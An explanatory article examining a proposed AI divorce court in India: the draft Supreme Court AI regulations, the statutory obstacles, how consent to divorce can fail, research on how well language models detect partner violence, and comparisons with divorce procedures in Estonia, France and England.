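Judges are also already accountable for the AI output they rely on. In March the same two justices considered a trial court's reliance on judgments that were allegedly AI-generated and did not exist. They said this may amount to misconduct and not merely a legal error, according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing “AI-Generated Fake Judgments”, Terms It Misconduct* (2026).

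### The pull towards adoption

Parts of the draft support Bagchi's proposal. Regulation 16(1) directs every court to look actively for AI tools that demonstrably improve access to justice, reduce delay or make administration more efficient, which are close to the reasons he gave in Jabalpur. The regulation also creates a presumption in favour of responsible adoption, and a court that refuses or restricts a tool must give written reasons. Regulation 17, headed "Innovation over Restraint", favours adoption when other things are equal.

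A high court could rely heavily on these rules to build the permitted parts of an AI divorce court. Its officials would find it hard to reject a night-time filing service merely because it was new. But the presumption does not extend to the divorce decree, because a proviso to Regulation 16(1) bars AI from replacing humans in making decisions. The proviso also bars AI from forecasting how disputes will end, which affects Bagchi's predictive verdicts.

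The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association, which represents the advocates entitled to file cases in the Supreme Court, has objected to this emphasis. In comments to Narasimha, it urged a cautious, phased introduction of AI, LiveLaw reports. It wants a more precautionary principle in place of "innovation over restraint". It would also keep AI out of work that directly affects litigants' rights until there are adequate safeguards, according to Bar and Bench's *SCAORA seeks removal of mandatory AI disclosure requirement for lawyers*. An order ending a marriage directly affects rights, so under this approach courts would let AI grant divorces late, if at all.

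The association's reasons include hallucinations, opaque systems and automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Automation bias matters most here because it threatens the version of the proposal that the draft allows. The association also wants the court to audit the AI tools it already uses before the new rules take effect, and it insists that human officers have the final say in decisions affecting litigants.

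Some of its other requests look more like self-interest. It wants seats for advocates on the new governing bodies, and it opposes a rule requiring lawyers to disclose when they have used AI to prepare a document. It argues that advocates are already personally responsible for everything they file, and suggests that they certify that they have checked every citation instead of disclosing AI use. That might well catch more fake precedents than a general statement that AI was involved. It would help less with divorce petitions, where an error is more likely to involve a date or a promised payment than a precedent.

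### Whether the Supreme Court can make these rules

The draft may also lack a legal basis. In *Whether Draft AI Rules Apply To High Courts*, Dave (2026), a Delhi lawyer, points out that the draft cites no source of legal power. Article 145 of the Constitution lets the Supreme Court make rules for its own practice and procedure, with the President's assent, but not a code for every court in the country. High courts follow the Supreme Court's precedents but do not answer to it administratively, and they supervise the courts below them under Article 227. Dave adds that the organisation of the lower courts is a matter for Parliament and the state legislatures.

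Dave's argument is strong against a code the Supreme Court imposes nationwide. It is weaker if each high court adopts the rules for its own state, since a high court could then rely on its own authority over family courts. The draft partly works this way because each Chief Justice chooses the starting date. Dave notes, however, that a national body would still set minimum standards that no high court could contradict. High courts can act alone on AI, and Kerala's introduced its own policy in 2025, according to Jagran.

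If Dave is right that the organisation of courts belongs to legislatures, the ban on AI adjudication might fall, but this would do little for Bagchi's proposal. Judges still could not create an AI divorce court by themselves, because only a legislature could set up a new kind of court that has no judge.

### What a legislature would have to change

The prohibitions in regulation 20 are absolute for courts, but Parliament could override them by passing a statute that authorises AI divorces. Under regulation 54, any other law prevails where it conflicts with the draft Regulations. For the same reason, the draft could not excuse a court from section 13B. Even if the AI Committee deleted regulation 20, a family court would still have to hear the couple and be satisfied that the petition was true.

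The Family Courts Act is written for human judges. A state government appoints family court judges with the agreement of the high court. They normally need at least seven years in judicial office or practice as an advocate, and they can't serve past the age of 62. These rules make no sense for software, so Parliament would first have to write a new provision giving an AI system the powers of a court. It would also have to amend the Hindu Marriage Act and, to include other couples, the Special Marriage Act and the Christian and Parsi statutes.

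A state could try the idea first, because both Parliament and the states may legislate on marriage and divorce. A state law that conflicts with an Act of Parliament needs the President's assent to prevail.

A dedicated court with a human judge would require none of this. Under the present law, a state could probably assign mutual-consent divorces to particular family court judges and give those judges AI tools to prepare the files. That would "hive off" the cases, in Bagchi's phrase, without changing the marriage statutes. The court could stay open all night only if some judges worked nights.

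The right to a hearing is another obstacle. Section 13B allows a decree only "after hearing the parties", and the same court must hear them and be satisfied. The hearing does not have to be in a courtroom, as the Madhya Pradesh High Court confirmed in a ruling on video hearings that Nai Dunia reported on 5 December.

Over a video link, a spouse still appears before a judge. If a chatbot questioned the couple and the judge later read the transcript, it is doubtful that the *court* would have heard them. The safest design under the present law is for the AI system to gather documents and suggest questions, and for the judge to put at least the important ones to each spouse. Letting the AI system conduct the hearing would require amending the law.

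An AI system's decision could also be difficult to review on appeal. A family court has to give reasons for its judgments, and a higher court ordinarily examines those reasons to test the decision. An AI system can produce fluent reasons, but they may not reflect how it reached the result. The draft tries to address this by barring unexplainable systems from any process that may materially affect a person's rights. It requires a system to explain its output in terms that a litigant without technical knowledge can follow, which could exclude many current language models if courts read the requirement strictly.

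Spouses can seldom appeal against a mutual-consent decree unless consent or the legal safeguards are in question, as in the Ranchi case. If software granted the decrees, Parliament would need to widen the right of appeal, perhaps by letting either spouse demand a fresh hearing before a judge within a fixed time. Regulation 52 of the draft would let people harmed by a prohibited use of AI complain to the court that used it, but a spouse who had remarried before the complaint arrived would be in a very difficult position.

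### Who decides, and who signs

Chandrachud's rule that "a human being decides and signs" goes beyond what the statutes require. He said the decision and its reasons must belong to the judge. According to Prokerala, he argued that appeal courts cannot hold a language model to account and that a model does not have a judge's constitutional responsibility. Human oversight of every decision is one of his five principles for AI in courts.

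Chandrachud and Bagchi both think judges spend too much time on the wrong work. Chandrachud called it a tragedy that Indian "judges spend their time doing work which should least occupy their time". But he wants to free judges from clerical work so that they can concentrate on deciding cases, whereas Bagchi would also free them from deciding mutual-consent divorces.

Anjaria said AI can find trends across hundreds of cases that people might miss, but it cannot decide what should be done in a particular case. Prokerala reports that he was speaking about both arbitration and the courts, at a meeting on digital dispute resolution.

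His distinction fits mutual-consent divorce fairly well. A program trained on past petitions would learn that judges grant nearly all those that reach the second motion, and it could be right almost every time by approving them all. The judge's job is to notice the unusual couple, such as the one in the Ranchi case, where the wife denied having agreed. This is an argument against a badly designed program, but it doesn't prove that no program could notice such a couple, or that a hurried judge will.

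Bagchi is cautious about AI. In February 2026 he sat on a bench that called it "absolutely uncalled for" for lawyers and litigants to draft petitions with AI, according to the Supreme Court Observer. His best reply to Chandrachud is that humans do decide a mutual-consent divorce, because the husband and wife decide it. The judge only checks their choice, and the law could entrust that check to a machine in the simplest cases, as long as a judge took over whenever a spouse hesitated or the papers didn't match. Muslim couples who use *mubarat* already end their marriages without a judge's decision. On this view, the principle worth defending is that nobody should lose a marriage against their will unless a human judge decides it.

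This is a better argument than the one he made in Jabalpur. It doesn't depend on calling the decree non-adjudicatory, which the draft's definition rules out. It is openly a case for Parliament to change what the law requires, and the change could begin with couples who have been apart for many years and have no children or property to settle. Chandrachud would probably still reject it, because he thinks a public order needs a public official who answers for it. Parliament could meet part of that concern by having an official issue the decree, though that would bring a human back into the process.

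Bagchi's reply works only if the system can identify the cases it should hand to a judge. A spouse acting under pressure may type the same answers as one who is glad to leave. If the system can't tell them apart, it will treat as simple the cases of some couples who most need a judge.

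## Checking that both spouses really agree

Human judges don't always notice that a spouse has not agreed. In April 2008 a Delhi judge ended a marriage thirteen days after the first hearing, although the wife had never come to court. Her husband had brought one woman to pose as her and another as the couple's lawyer. The wife learned of the divorce about seven months later from a colleague or friend of his, according to the Delhi High Court's *Sarabjit Singh vs Ms. Gurpal Kaur* (2012).

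The fraud was clumsy. The Delhi bar council had no record of the lawyer, and one of the addresses she gave did not exist. Someone had later swapped the impostor's photograph on the petition for the wife's and left the old staple marks underneath. The judge called the supposed wife back to confirm that the husband's cheque had cleared, but nobody established who she was.

The Delhi High Court conceded that judges usually look at the passport photograph on the front of the petition and don't compare it with the wedding pictures, where the bride is dressed up. It upheld the cancellation of the decree. It also told family court judges to sign the photographs when they record statements, and told court staff to check every lawyer's enrolment number.

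### How consent fails

Impersonation is relatively easy to prove, because the wife was either in court or somewhere else (in this case, marking exam papers). It is harder to prove that a spouse who did come to court agreed only because she was deceived or pressured. In the Delhi High Court's *Priyanka Pandey vs Gautam Kumar Shukla* (2025), a wife said her husband had told her the hearings were a formality for getting a marriage certificate. She said he prompted her to say yes when the judge asked whether she had received the settlement money. At the second motion, by her account, he had her accept a bank draft in front of the judge, then snatched it from her outside. She said she was suspicious by then, but he threatened to kill himself and leave a note blaming her.

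The court didn't believe her, because the family court had spoken to both spouses and asked her about the money at both stages, and she had an MBA. Her education is a fair reason to doubt that she mistook a divorce for a marriage certificate, but it does little to rule out the threat, since graduates can be frightened too.

Other spouses describe pressure from their circumstances. In the Gujarat High Court's *Manisha Anand vs Nilesh Anand* (2024), a wife said she had signed under pressure while her mother was seriously ill. The family court had waived the cooling-off period and granted the divorce ten weeks after the petition, recording that nobody had obtained consent by force, fraud or undue influence. The wife produced photographs of the couple out together after they had filed. Her husband's lawyer answered that she had wanted to settle in Australia and had flown there about two weeks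 after the divorce.

A wife told the Delhi High Court (2025) on appeal that her husband had coerced her into the second motion while she was living on the second floor of the matrimonial home and getting no money from him. Another woman told the Madhya Pradesh High Court (2025) that she had been of unsound mind when her husband obtained the decree, and filed two prescriptions from a neuropsychiatrist.

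Consent can also be part of a bargain, as in the Patna case, where the wife was to help end a criminal case against her husband. Withdrawing from such a bargain is lawful but can leave a spouse worse off. TaxGuru's *SC Quashed DV Proceedings After Wife Backtracks on Mediated Settlement* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court quashed the domestic violence proceedings in one case after the wife agreed in mediation to a mutual-consent divorce and ₹15 million, then backed out.

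Husbands also change their minds. In December 2024 a family court in Kolhapur refused to let a husband withdraw his consent, and he challenged the refusal in the Bombay High Court, according to a judgment reproduced by LatestLaws (2025). The refusal seems to conflict with *Sureshta Devi*, under which consent must last until the decree.

Judges sometimes infer consent that the spouses have not jointly given. In September 2025 the Delhi High Court set aside a mutual-consent decree because the couple had never filed a joint petition. The family court had inferred agreement from what each had asked for separately. The judges wrote that consent cannot be "substituted by the subjective satisfaction of the Court", according to Bar and Bench's *Divorce by mutual consent can be granted only if both parties jointly*. Even a simple program that checked for a joint petition would have avoided this mistake.

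Undoing a decree is difficult. According to the Delhi High Court, the Supreme Court told Manisha Anand in February 2025 that her remedy was to ask the family court to recall its decree. A spouse must therefore convince the family court that it was wrong to record her consent as free. This can work. According to Court Kutchehry's *Padam Singh Vs Reema @ Virender Kaur*, a trial court cancelled a 2009 decree after finding that the husband had deceived both his wife and the court. But when the wife on the second floor asked for a recall, the family court refused.

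These cases are a poor guide to how often consent fails, because a spouse who stays silent out of fear never appears in the law reports, and one who regrets a fair settlement may appear there alleging fraud. Judgments are also vague about how long judges spend asking spouses whether they agree. For example, the family court in *Priyanka Pandey* wrote that it had tried to reconcile the couple "for considerable time".

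### What an AI system could do

Identity is the easiest thing to check. Software could match each spouse's face with an identity document and the wedding photographs, and look up the lawyer in the bar council's register. These checks would probably have exposed the Delhi impostor at the first hearing.

A face match alone would not be enough, because an impostor's face would match a forged Aadhaar card (India's national identity card) bearing the impostor's own photograph. The system would also have to check the card against the government's records. In the Madhya Pradesh High Court's *Smt. Himanshi Soni vs Raja Mahobiya* (2025), a wife alleged that another woman had used a different Aadhaar card to obtain a divorce in her name. The divorce was not by mutual consent, and the court sent the allegation back to the family court for an inquiry.

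Separate interviews would probably help more. The judge in the 2008 impostor case took a joint statement from the two people in front of him or her. So did the judge in a 2003 divorce that took about a week, which the wife went to court to undo in 2006, according to a judgment on Indian Kanoon. A wife whose husband is standing next to her can't easily say that he has threatened her. An AI system could speak to each spouse alone, in that spouse's own language, and ask open questions:

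- What will change for you after the court makes its order?
- Where has each of you been sleeping this month?
- What have you received so far, and who has it now?
- What would happen if you said no?

If Priyanka Pandey really thought she was getting a marriage certificate, the first question might have revealed it. A recording would also give a judge something to examine if a spouse later asked for a recall. Currently, the two sides may be arguing about a whispered prompt that no one wrote down.

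The interview would have to take place somewhere private, which is hard to ensure with a 24-hour service that couples use from home. A husband can sit beside his wife while she answers on her phone, or read the messages afterwards. A booth at the courthouse would be safer, though less convenient.

The system could then compare the two interviews with each other and with the petition. It could point out that the husband says they separated in March and the wife says August, or that both give the same current address. Honest couples will also disagree about dates, so a mismatch is only a reason to ask again.

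The system could do something similar with the terms. The petition in the impostor case gave the wife ₹200,000 to settle every claim, including the child's maintenance, and let the father take custody when the child turned eight. The real wife said her husband had recently sold a flat for ₹4.5 million. A program given both figures could flag the deal. Still, people freely accept bad terms to leave sooner, and a spouse with a good salary may not want maintenance.

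### What regulation 20(1)(d) forbids

The draft Regulations would restrict how the system reports what it finds. Regulation 20(1)(d) bars AI from "Risk Scoring" for any purpose in court, and gives determining the credibility of parties or witnesses as an example. However, the definition in regulation 3 covers only scores that estimate the probability of future behaviour, such as failing to appear in court, and so does not cover whether a wife is telling the truth about last year.

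A narrow reading of the ban would therefore miss most judgements about credibility and make the example almost pointless. A court would more likely read the ban broadly, as barring any AI system from grading how believable a spouse is. Renaming the result a "coercion score" would not help much, because a high score would still mean that the judge should doubt the spouse who says she agrees freely.

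A simple red or green flag may also break the rule, because the definition covers categorical scores as well as numerical ones. It would be safer to give the judge the answers and the discrepancies without a verdict on the person. The court could also set some rules in advance, such as an automatic private hearing for anyone who reports a threat. The hearing would then depend on what the spouse said, not on an estimate of whether it was true.

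Other parts of the draft, published by the Supreme Court of India (2026), leave room for most of the remaining work:

| Task | Position under the draft Regulations |
|---|---|
| Checking documents and identity | Allowed for fraud detection in administrative processes, if a person reviews every result before anyone acts on it |
| Translating a spouse's papers | Allowed, if a person verifies the translation |
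| Explaining the procedure through a chatbot | Allowed under human oversight |
| Asking a spouse about threats | Not on the list, so it needs specific written approval |
| Watching a spouse's face or voice throughout a hearing for signs of fear | Probably forbidden as continuous monitoring |

Regulation 6(2), which a court could easily overlook, bars any AI system that introduces or amplifies bias on grounds including sex and language. Recent studies suggest that some language models would have trouble meeting this requirement.

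### How well language models detect abuse

*Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable results. The researchers surveyed 180 people who had lived through partner violence, suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or substance misuse, and turned their answers into short case descriptions. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, both now old models, identified the right type of risk every time. On the 50 partner-violence cases, their severity ratings matched the person's own 88% and 86% of the time, respectively.

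A family court would have a harder task than the one in this test, because each description stated one problem openly. Every description also contained a real risk, so the test could not measure how often the models would raise a false alarm. Vowels and colleagues also cite an earlier trial in which a therapy chatbot detected risk in only a minority of the cases where a human reader did.

Models agree much less when accounts are vaguer. Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, took 475 posts from a relationship advice forum, many by people who may not have recognised their situation as abuse. They rewrote each post for all four combinations of male and female victim and perpetrator, and asked four models whether it described partner violence. The share of yes answers ranged from 12% to 40%, depending on the model and the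 genders. A court's choice of supplier could triple the number of couples it flagged.

All four models were also less likely to identify violence when a woman mistreated a man than when a man mistreated a woman in an otherwise identical story. For two of the models the gap was under one percentage point. The GPT model flagged violence in 16% of the stories with a female victim and 12% of those with a male one. Because no expert had labelled the posts, the study can't show which answers were right, only that the victim's and perpetrator's sex changed them.

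The language a person writes in can matter more. Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *Same violence, different answer*, gave seven models a message from a woman who wanted help writing an apology to her boyfriend for refusing to let him track her phone. The researchers scored 3,528 replies in nine languages. In every language, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to write the apology. The other five models declined outright 70% of the time in English and 36% in Hindi.

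Small changes in the story also affected the replies. Among those five models' Hindi replies, 53% described the tracking as a form of control when the boyfriend spoke only of love, and 83% did when he also said he wanted to keep her safe. By a less certain measure, 49% of the Hindi replies endorsed the woman's self-blame or presented the surveillance as devotion, compared with 10% of the English replies.

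Two of the models always declined, so a court could probably avoid much of this by choosing the right model. But Hindi was the only Indian language in the test, and many family courts hear couples in Tamil, Bengali or Marathi. Chang and colleagues also tested how models answer a request for help, whereas a court's system would interview the spouses and be instructed to look for pressure. A court would have to test its own system in each language it uses.

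A more basic problem with applying these results is that abuse and coerced consent are different things. A woman with a violent husband may badly want the divorce, and a screen that delayed every abused spouse's case would keep some of the people who most need to leave in their marriages. A husband who has never been violent can also trick his wife into signing. The system has to find out whether a spouse wants *this* divorce on *these* terms, which none of the three studies tested.

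### How well people do

Human screening has similar weaknesses. *Single Question vs Ongoing Violence Assessment Tool for Intimate Partner Violence Screening* (Nonawzki, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports on 400 women in a US emergency department in 2013. Research assistants took each woman to a private room and read out either one question, about whether anyone had hurt her in the past year, or four statements about her partner. Nearly all the women then took a standard 30-question survey, and the researchers treated its result as the truth.

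The single question identified 53% of the women the survey classed as abused, and the four statements identified 75%. Both wrongly flagged about 6% or 7% of the other women. The detection rates are rough because they rest on just 15 abused women in one group and 12 in the other.

General questions can do far worse. Nonawzki and colleagues cite a primary care study in which "Do you feel safe at home?" identified 8.8% of abused women but also flagged 8.8% of the others, so the answer did not help distinguish the two groups. A judge who asks a wife in open court whether anyone has pressured her is asking a similarly general question, with less privacy.

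Training may not fix this quickly. *A brief educational intervention to improve health service responsiveness*, an Australian study, found that brief training in how to ask about violence did not by itself raise the number of cases health staff found, although the pandemic may have affected the result. Some evidence also favours machines, as Nonawzki and colleagues note that in earlier studies people disclosed more partner violence to a computer than to a person, probably because it felt more private.

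### Ten thousand petitions

As an illustration, suppose that couples file 10,000 joint petitions and that in 300 of them one spouse has not freely agreed. Suppose also that an AI screen catches 80% of these 300 and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The other rows show what would happen if the health-care questions worked equally well on coerced consent, which is not a safe assumption.

| Screen | Coerced cases found | Coerced cases missed | Sound cases flagged | Share of flags that are right |
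|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system (assumed rates) | 240 | 60 | 970 | 20% |
| Four statements, read by a person | 225 | 75 | 698 | 24% |
| One question about being hurt | 160 | 140 | 572 | 22% |
| "Do you feel safe at home?" | 26 | 274 | 854 | 3% |

The AI system sends 1,210 couples to a judge, and in four out of five of those cases both spouses really do agree. If the law let the system grant the other 8,790 divorces by itself, 60 people would be divorced without having agreed, or about one for every 150 decrees.

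The judge still has to recognise the coerced cases among the 1,210. If the judge spots three-quarters of them, the court stops 180 and misses 120, half because of the software and half because of the judge. That is only slightly better than the 140 missed by a person who asks everyone one blunt question in private. If the judge also questions the couples the software did not flag, and catches half of the 60 coerced cases among them, the total missed falls to 90.

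The results also depend heavily on how common coercion is. If 50 of the 10,000 petitions were coerced, the same system would correctly flag 40 and wrongly flag 995 sound ones, so about one flag in 26 would be right. A judge who had just cleared 25 couples in a row might examine the next one less carefully.

The harm from a wrong flag can be minor or serious, depending on what the court does next. In January 2017 a family court in Jabalpur dismissed a joint petition because it doubted the wife's identity. Her papers gave different surnames, and her voter card named another man as her husband. She had been living with that man since about a week after she married her co-petitioner, and her father had confirmed that marriage in court. The Madhya Pradesh High Court reversed the dismissal and granted the divorce more than eight years later, in *Mahendra Kumar Raina vs Jyoti Verma @ Jyoti Raina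 @ Jyoti Saket* (2025).

Name-matching software would have raised the same flag. The flag would have done little harm if it had led to a short hearing the following week where the father could explain. An AI divorce court should therefore never be able to refuse a petition because of a flag, only pass it to a judge.

The case for AI at this step is strongest when the alternative is a hurried judge who questions both spouses together. Such a hearing may miss most coerced spouses, and software that gave each spouse twenty private minutes could well find more. But courts could get part of that benefit without AI by having the judge or a trained counsellor interview each spouse alone. A judge who hears of a threat can also stop the case and ask what the spouse needs, and some people may speak up only to someone with that power.

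The court must protect a spouse who answers honestly, whoever asks the questions. If judges hold private interviews only with couples the system has flagged, a controlling husband will guess that his wife's answers prompted the interview. If judges also interviewed some of the other couples at random, being called in would not show that she had said anything. The random interviews would also help auditors of a pilot estimate how many cases the system had missed.

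## How other countries handle agreed divorces without a judge

Some countries let couples divorce without AI and without a judge looking closely at their case. In Estonia, a local registrar ends the marriage after meeting both spouses. In France, two lawyers draw up the couple's agreement and a notary files it. In England and Wales, a judge still makes the order, but for several hundred couples at a time. India could adopt any of these procedures instead of building an AI divorce court, although Parliament would have to change the law.

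### Estonia: one meeting with a registrar

Estonian spouses who agree can divorce at a registry office or before a notary. They normally need a court only if they disagree about the divorce or its circumstances, according to the European e-Justice Portal's *Divorce and legal separation*. To use the registry office, both must live in Estonia and confirm in a joint application that they have no dispute about children, joint property or maintenance. The registrar settles none of these matters. Parents keep joint custody after the divorce, and either can later ask a court to change it.

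The registrar sets a date one to three months after the application, and both spouses must attend, according to Tartu City Government's *Divorce*. A spouse with a good reason to be absent must send a consent authenticated by a notary. This is stricter than India's practice of letting a parent or sibling stand in. The application lapses if the couple fail to appear without giving a reason, so a spouse who has second thoughts can in effect stop the divorce by staying at home. The fee is €90.

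Since December 2024, couples in Estonia have also been able to apply for divorce online. One spouse opens a form pre-filled with state data about the couple, and the other then completes it. After a 30-day reflection period, they meet an official once, according to The Baltic Times' *Application for divorce can now be filed electronically in Estonia* (2024). Previously they had to attend two meetings. Because the spouses no longer need to be in the same room when they first apply, one of them may find it slightly easier to refuse.

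Couples in Estonia quickly took up online divorce applications. These made up 53% of the total in early figures, according to Delano's *With online divorce, Estonia's government services go 100% digital*, and about 60% by July 2025, according to Fakti. But Estonia has few divorces by Indian standards, with 3,062 registered in 2025, according to Via Baltica's *Estonia*.

Estonia says all its government services are now digital, but it still requires divorcing couples to meet an official. How much this protects a frightened spouse depends on what the official asks, and the city of Tartu's public guidance covers attendance and documents but doesn't mention those questions.

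### France: two lawyers and a notary

France allows agreed divorces without a judge under a law passed in 2016. Each spouse must have a separate lawyer. The lawyers write an agreement covering the divorce and its consequences, and each sends the draft to their own client by registered letter. The spouses then have 15 days to think before they can sign. After they sign, a notary files the agreement, and the filing dissolves the marriage, according to Notaires de Paris' *Divorce sans juge*.

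The notary does much less than a judge would. The French Ministry of Justice says the notary checks the required contents, the signatures and the 15-day reflection period, but not whether the spouses really consent or whether the terms are fair. Neither the couple nor their lawyers appear before the notary. Checking consent is entirely the lawyers' job, as the French bar council, the Conseil national des barreaux, emphasises in *Divorce par consentement mutuel par acte d'avocats* (2017).

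French lawyers had opposed an earlier plan to hand agreed divorces to notaries. According to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale, they objected that a 2004 law had just strengthened judges' oversight of free and informed consent, and that judges could refuse an unfair agreement. The 2016 law partly meets this objection by giving each spouse an independent adviser. A wife whose husband has dictated the terms can at least discuss them with an adviser he did not hire, which she cannot do in many Indian hearings.

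Children have a separate safeguard. If a child is old enough to understand, the parents must explain that he or she can ask to speak to a judge, and the agreement must record that the child declined. If the child does want a hearing, the case goes to court and a judge must approve the agreement, according to LexisNexis's guide to the procedure. The weakness is that the parents, who want the quicker route, explain the choice to the child.

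The process takes from a few weeks to a few months, according to the notaries' office Bauchet Trussart Melin in *Couple / Séparation*. It saves a judge's time, but the couple pay for two lawyers, which many Indian couples could not afford without legal aid. It also depends on both lawyers being genuine, and in the 2008 Delhi case the husband had also brought an impostor to pose as a lawyer.

### England and Wales: an online portal

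The courts service for England and Wales began moving divorce online in 2017. Since April 2022 it has managed every divorce digitally, at a rate of just under 10,000 a month. The High Court's *The Lord Chancellor v 79 Divorced Couples* (2024) describes who does what in a standard case:

1. One spouse, or both together, apply through the portal. Court staff check the application, deal with the fee and issue it.
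2. After 20 weeks, the applicant asks for a conditional order. A legal adviser on the court's staff considers the file and certifies that the applicant is entitled to the order.
3. A district judge in Birmingham makes the conditional order, along with several hundred others on the same list.
4. Six weeks later, the applicant can ask for the final order, which ends the marriage. The court issues it as an administrative step, with no judge or legal adviser involved.

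In the third step, the judges do not have the time "to consider the individual cases". A judge makes the order, but the legal adviser is the only legally trained person who looks at the file.

English courts can work this way because Parliament removed most of what a judge used to decide. Under a 2020 Act, the court must accept the applicant's statement that the marriage has broken down. One spouse can apply alone, and the other can almost never contest it. The law no longer requires both spouses to agree, so nobody has to check that they do. A mutual-consent divorce in India depends on that agreement, so copying the English portal without changing the law behind it would leave out the main safeguard, which is checking that both spouses consent.

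Divorce in England is also slow. The two waiting periods add up to 26 weeks. In January to March 2026, the average time from application was 39 weeks to conditional order and 67 weeks to final order, according to official figures reported by Today's Family Lawyer. Only 28% of that quarter's 28,632 applications were joint, so these averages mostly describe cases that one spouse began alone. Demand has been fairly steady since. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Family court* (2026) reports 26,956 new matrimonial cases for April to June, including annulments and separations.

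The two averages are 28 weeks apart, although the law requires a wait of only six weeks between the orders. The court is probably not the main cause of the delay, since it can issue a final order within half an hour of the request. Many applicants may be choosing to wait until they have settled their finances, in which case a faster court would not help them much.

The three systems divide the work as follows.

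| | Estonia, registry office | France, without a judge | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the papers | Registrar | Two lawyers, then a notary | Court staff and a legal adviser |
| Who can check that both agree | Registrar, at a meeting with both | Each spouse's own lawyer | Nobody, as one spouse can apply alone |
| What ends the marriage | Registrar's entry | Notary's filing | Final order issued by the court's staff or system |
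| Children | Spouses declare no dispute, and joint custody continues | A child can ask to see a judge | Parents can use the 20 weeks to agree arrangements |
| Shortest normal wait | One month | 15 days | About six months |
| Cost | €90 | Two lawyers' fees, plus the notary's | £612 court fee in April 2025, according to DNA Legal's *Family Dispute Statistics UK 2026* |

### Seventy-nine divorces that began a day early

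English law does not let anyone apply for a divorce in the first year of marriage, so a couple who married on 1 April 2021 could first apply on 2 April 2022. A software error in the online divorce system let people apply on the anniversary itself, one day too soon. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, one supposed advantage of moving divorce online was that the system would stop people applying before they were eligible.

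This went on from 6 April 2022 until November, when a judge noticed one early case. The courts service corrected the portal but did not look for other cases. In April 2024 a legal adviser found a second, and a proper search then identified 96. By then, 79 couples had received final orders and at least 11 people had remarried.

The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, asked the High Court to declare that the 79 marriages were over. Earlier judges had treated a divorce of this kind as void, meaning it had never legally happened. The court declined to follow them, relying on two more recent rulings by the UK's highest court. Under those rulings, when a statute sets a requirement but does not state the consequence of breaking it, judges must work out what Parliament would have intended.

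The court thought it "inconceivable" that Parliament wanted a one-day error to cancel a completed divorce automatically. Couples would still be married, any later marriage would be void, the status of children born since would be in doubt, and orders dividing homes and pensions would fail. The court therefore held that the divorces were voidable, meaning they stood unless a judge set them aside. It gave the spouses until the end of January 2025 to object.

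The software caused the mistake, but people also missed it. In each of the 79 cases, a legal adviser certified the file and a judge made an order, although they could have checked the marriage date. Under India's draft Regulations, a judge's review could be just as cursory. In four cases after the software was repaired, applicants entered the wrong wedding date, and court staff corrected it without noticing that the new date showed that the application was too early.

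One advantage of the fixed-rule software was that it made the same mistake every time, so a single search could find the other couples. The courts service could have avoided nearly all the harm by running that search in November 2022. A language model that misread one couple's separation date might read the next couple's correctly, so the court would have to reopen every file to find the errors.

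### The wrong couple

On 3 October 2023, a staff member at a London law firm opened the wrong client's file when applying for a final divorce order. The firm submitted the application at 5.14 pm and the court's system granted it at 5.35 pm, ending a 22-year marriage while the spouses were still disputing their finances. The solicitors noticed the mistake two days later and asked the court the next day to undo the order.

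In the High Court case *Williams v Williams* (2024), Sir Andrew McFarlane, the senior family judge in England and Wales, refused to set aside a final divorce order. The wife had not told her solicitors to apply for it, but they had general authority to act for her, and the court was entitled to rely on that. She was eligible for the final order because the couple already had a conditional one. He found no reported case in which a judge had set aside a final divorce order after the court had followed the correct procedure. Even if he had the power, he would not have used it, because spouses and others need to be able to rely on a final divorce.

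He also rejected the suggestion that one wrong click had caused the divorce. The user had to go through several screens showing the couple's names and then confirm the request. The member of staff completed all these steps in the wrong file. The precautions are sensible, but they offer little protection when users are sure they have the right file open.

The wife's barrister raised the more serious possibility that a violent husband could force his wife to request the final order on the portal. The husband's barrister accepted that fraud or duress might be different, but said this was not such a case. The High Court did not have to decide what would happen if it were, so a coerced spouse in England can't be confident that a court would undo the order.

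Indian law would probably have prevented this mistake, because both spouses must join in the second motion. But the speed of the English system made the mistake harder to correct. If the court had held the order for a week and told both spouses it was coming, the solicitors would have had time to withdraw the request. An AI divorce court could easily add such a delay, though it would lose some of the speed that makes the idea attractive.

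### The Estonian "robot judge"

Estonia does not use AI to decide court cases, although it is the usual example of a country that does. In March 2019 the magazine *Wired* reported that the country was designing a "robot judge", and other outlets repeated the story. Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz*, for instance, reported that officials wanted a system that would decide claims of less than €7,000, with an appeal to a human judge.

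The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) called the *Wired* article misleading and said that the Estonian public sector had never had an AI judge project "or even an ambition" for one. More recently, the law firm Ellex's summary *Robot judge* said that no AI judges are in use in Estonia, and the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026) found that courts there use AI mainly for support tasks such as transcription and translation.

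Estonia does have a procedure that resembles the story. A creditor owed up to €8,000 can ask for a payment order through the national e-filing system. A computer generates the order from the information the parties supply, and the creditor can enforce it like a judgment. People still check some points, such as whether the court has jurisdiction and whether the debtor received the papers. The procedure follows a few fixed steps and is for claims the debtor does not seriously contest. In 2022 the ministry said about half of all civil cases went through the department that handles these orders.

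Estonia's expedited payment order procedure is probably the closest foreign parallel to Bagchi's idea, since it automates uncontested cases. But Estonian courts agreed to stop using it for consumer loans, according to ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases*. In these cases a court has to check whether the lender behaved responsibly, and the procedure leaves no room for evidence, a problem that also matters for divorce. Kai Härmand, who heads the civil division of one of the courts, said the orders were just "creating more debtors".

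Many of those borrowers had not objected, but the law still required someone to check the loan. Similarly, neither spouse objects in a divorce under section 13B, but the court must still satisfy itself that their consent is genuine.

Under Estonia's judicial plan for 2024 to 2030, AI would manage simpler procedures and draft decisions in standardised cases, while judges would keep final responsibility. In 2020 the country's chief justice, Villu Kõve, said that AI might one day handle some standard matters "from beginning to end", with people handling disputes and appeals. He limited this to matters that involve no discretion, which would exclude an Indian court's decision to waive the cooling-off period.

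Bagchi has no precedent in Estonia, France or England for an AI system that grants divorces. The ministry's denial does not rule out the possibility that a court elsewhere lets AI decide civil cases.

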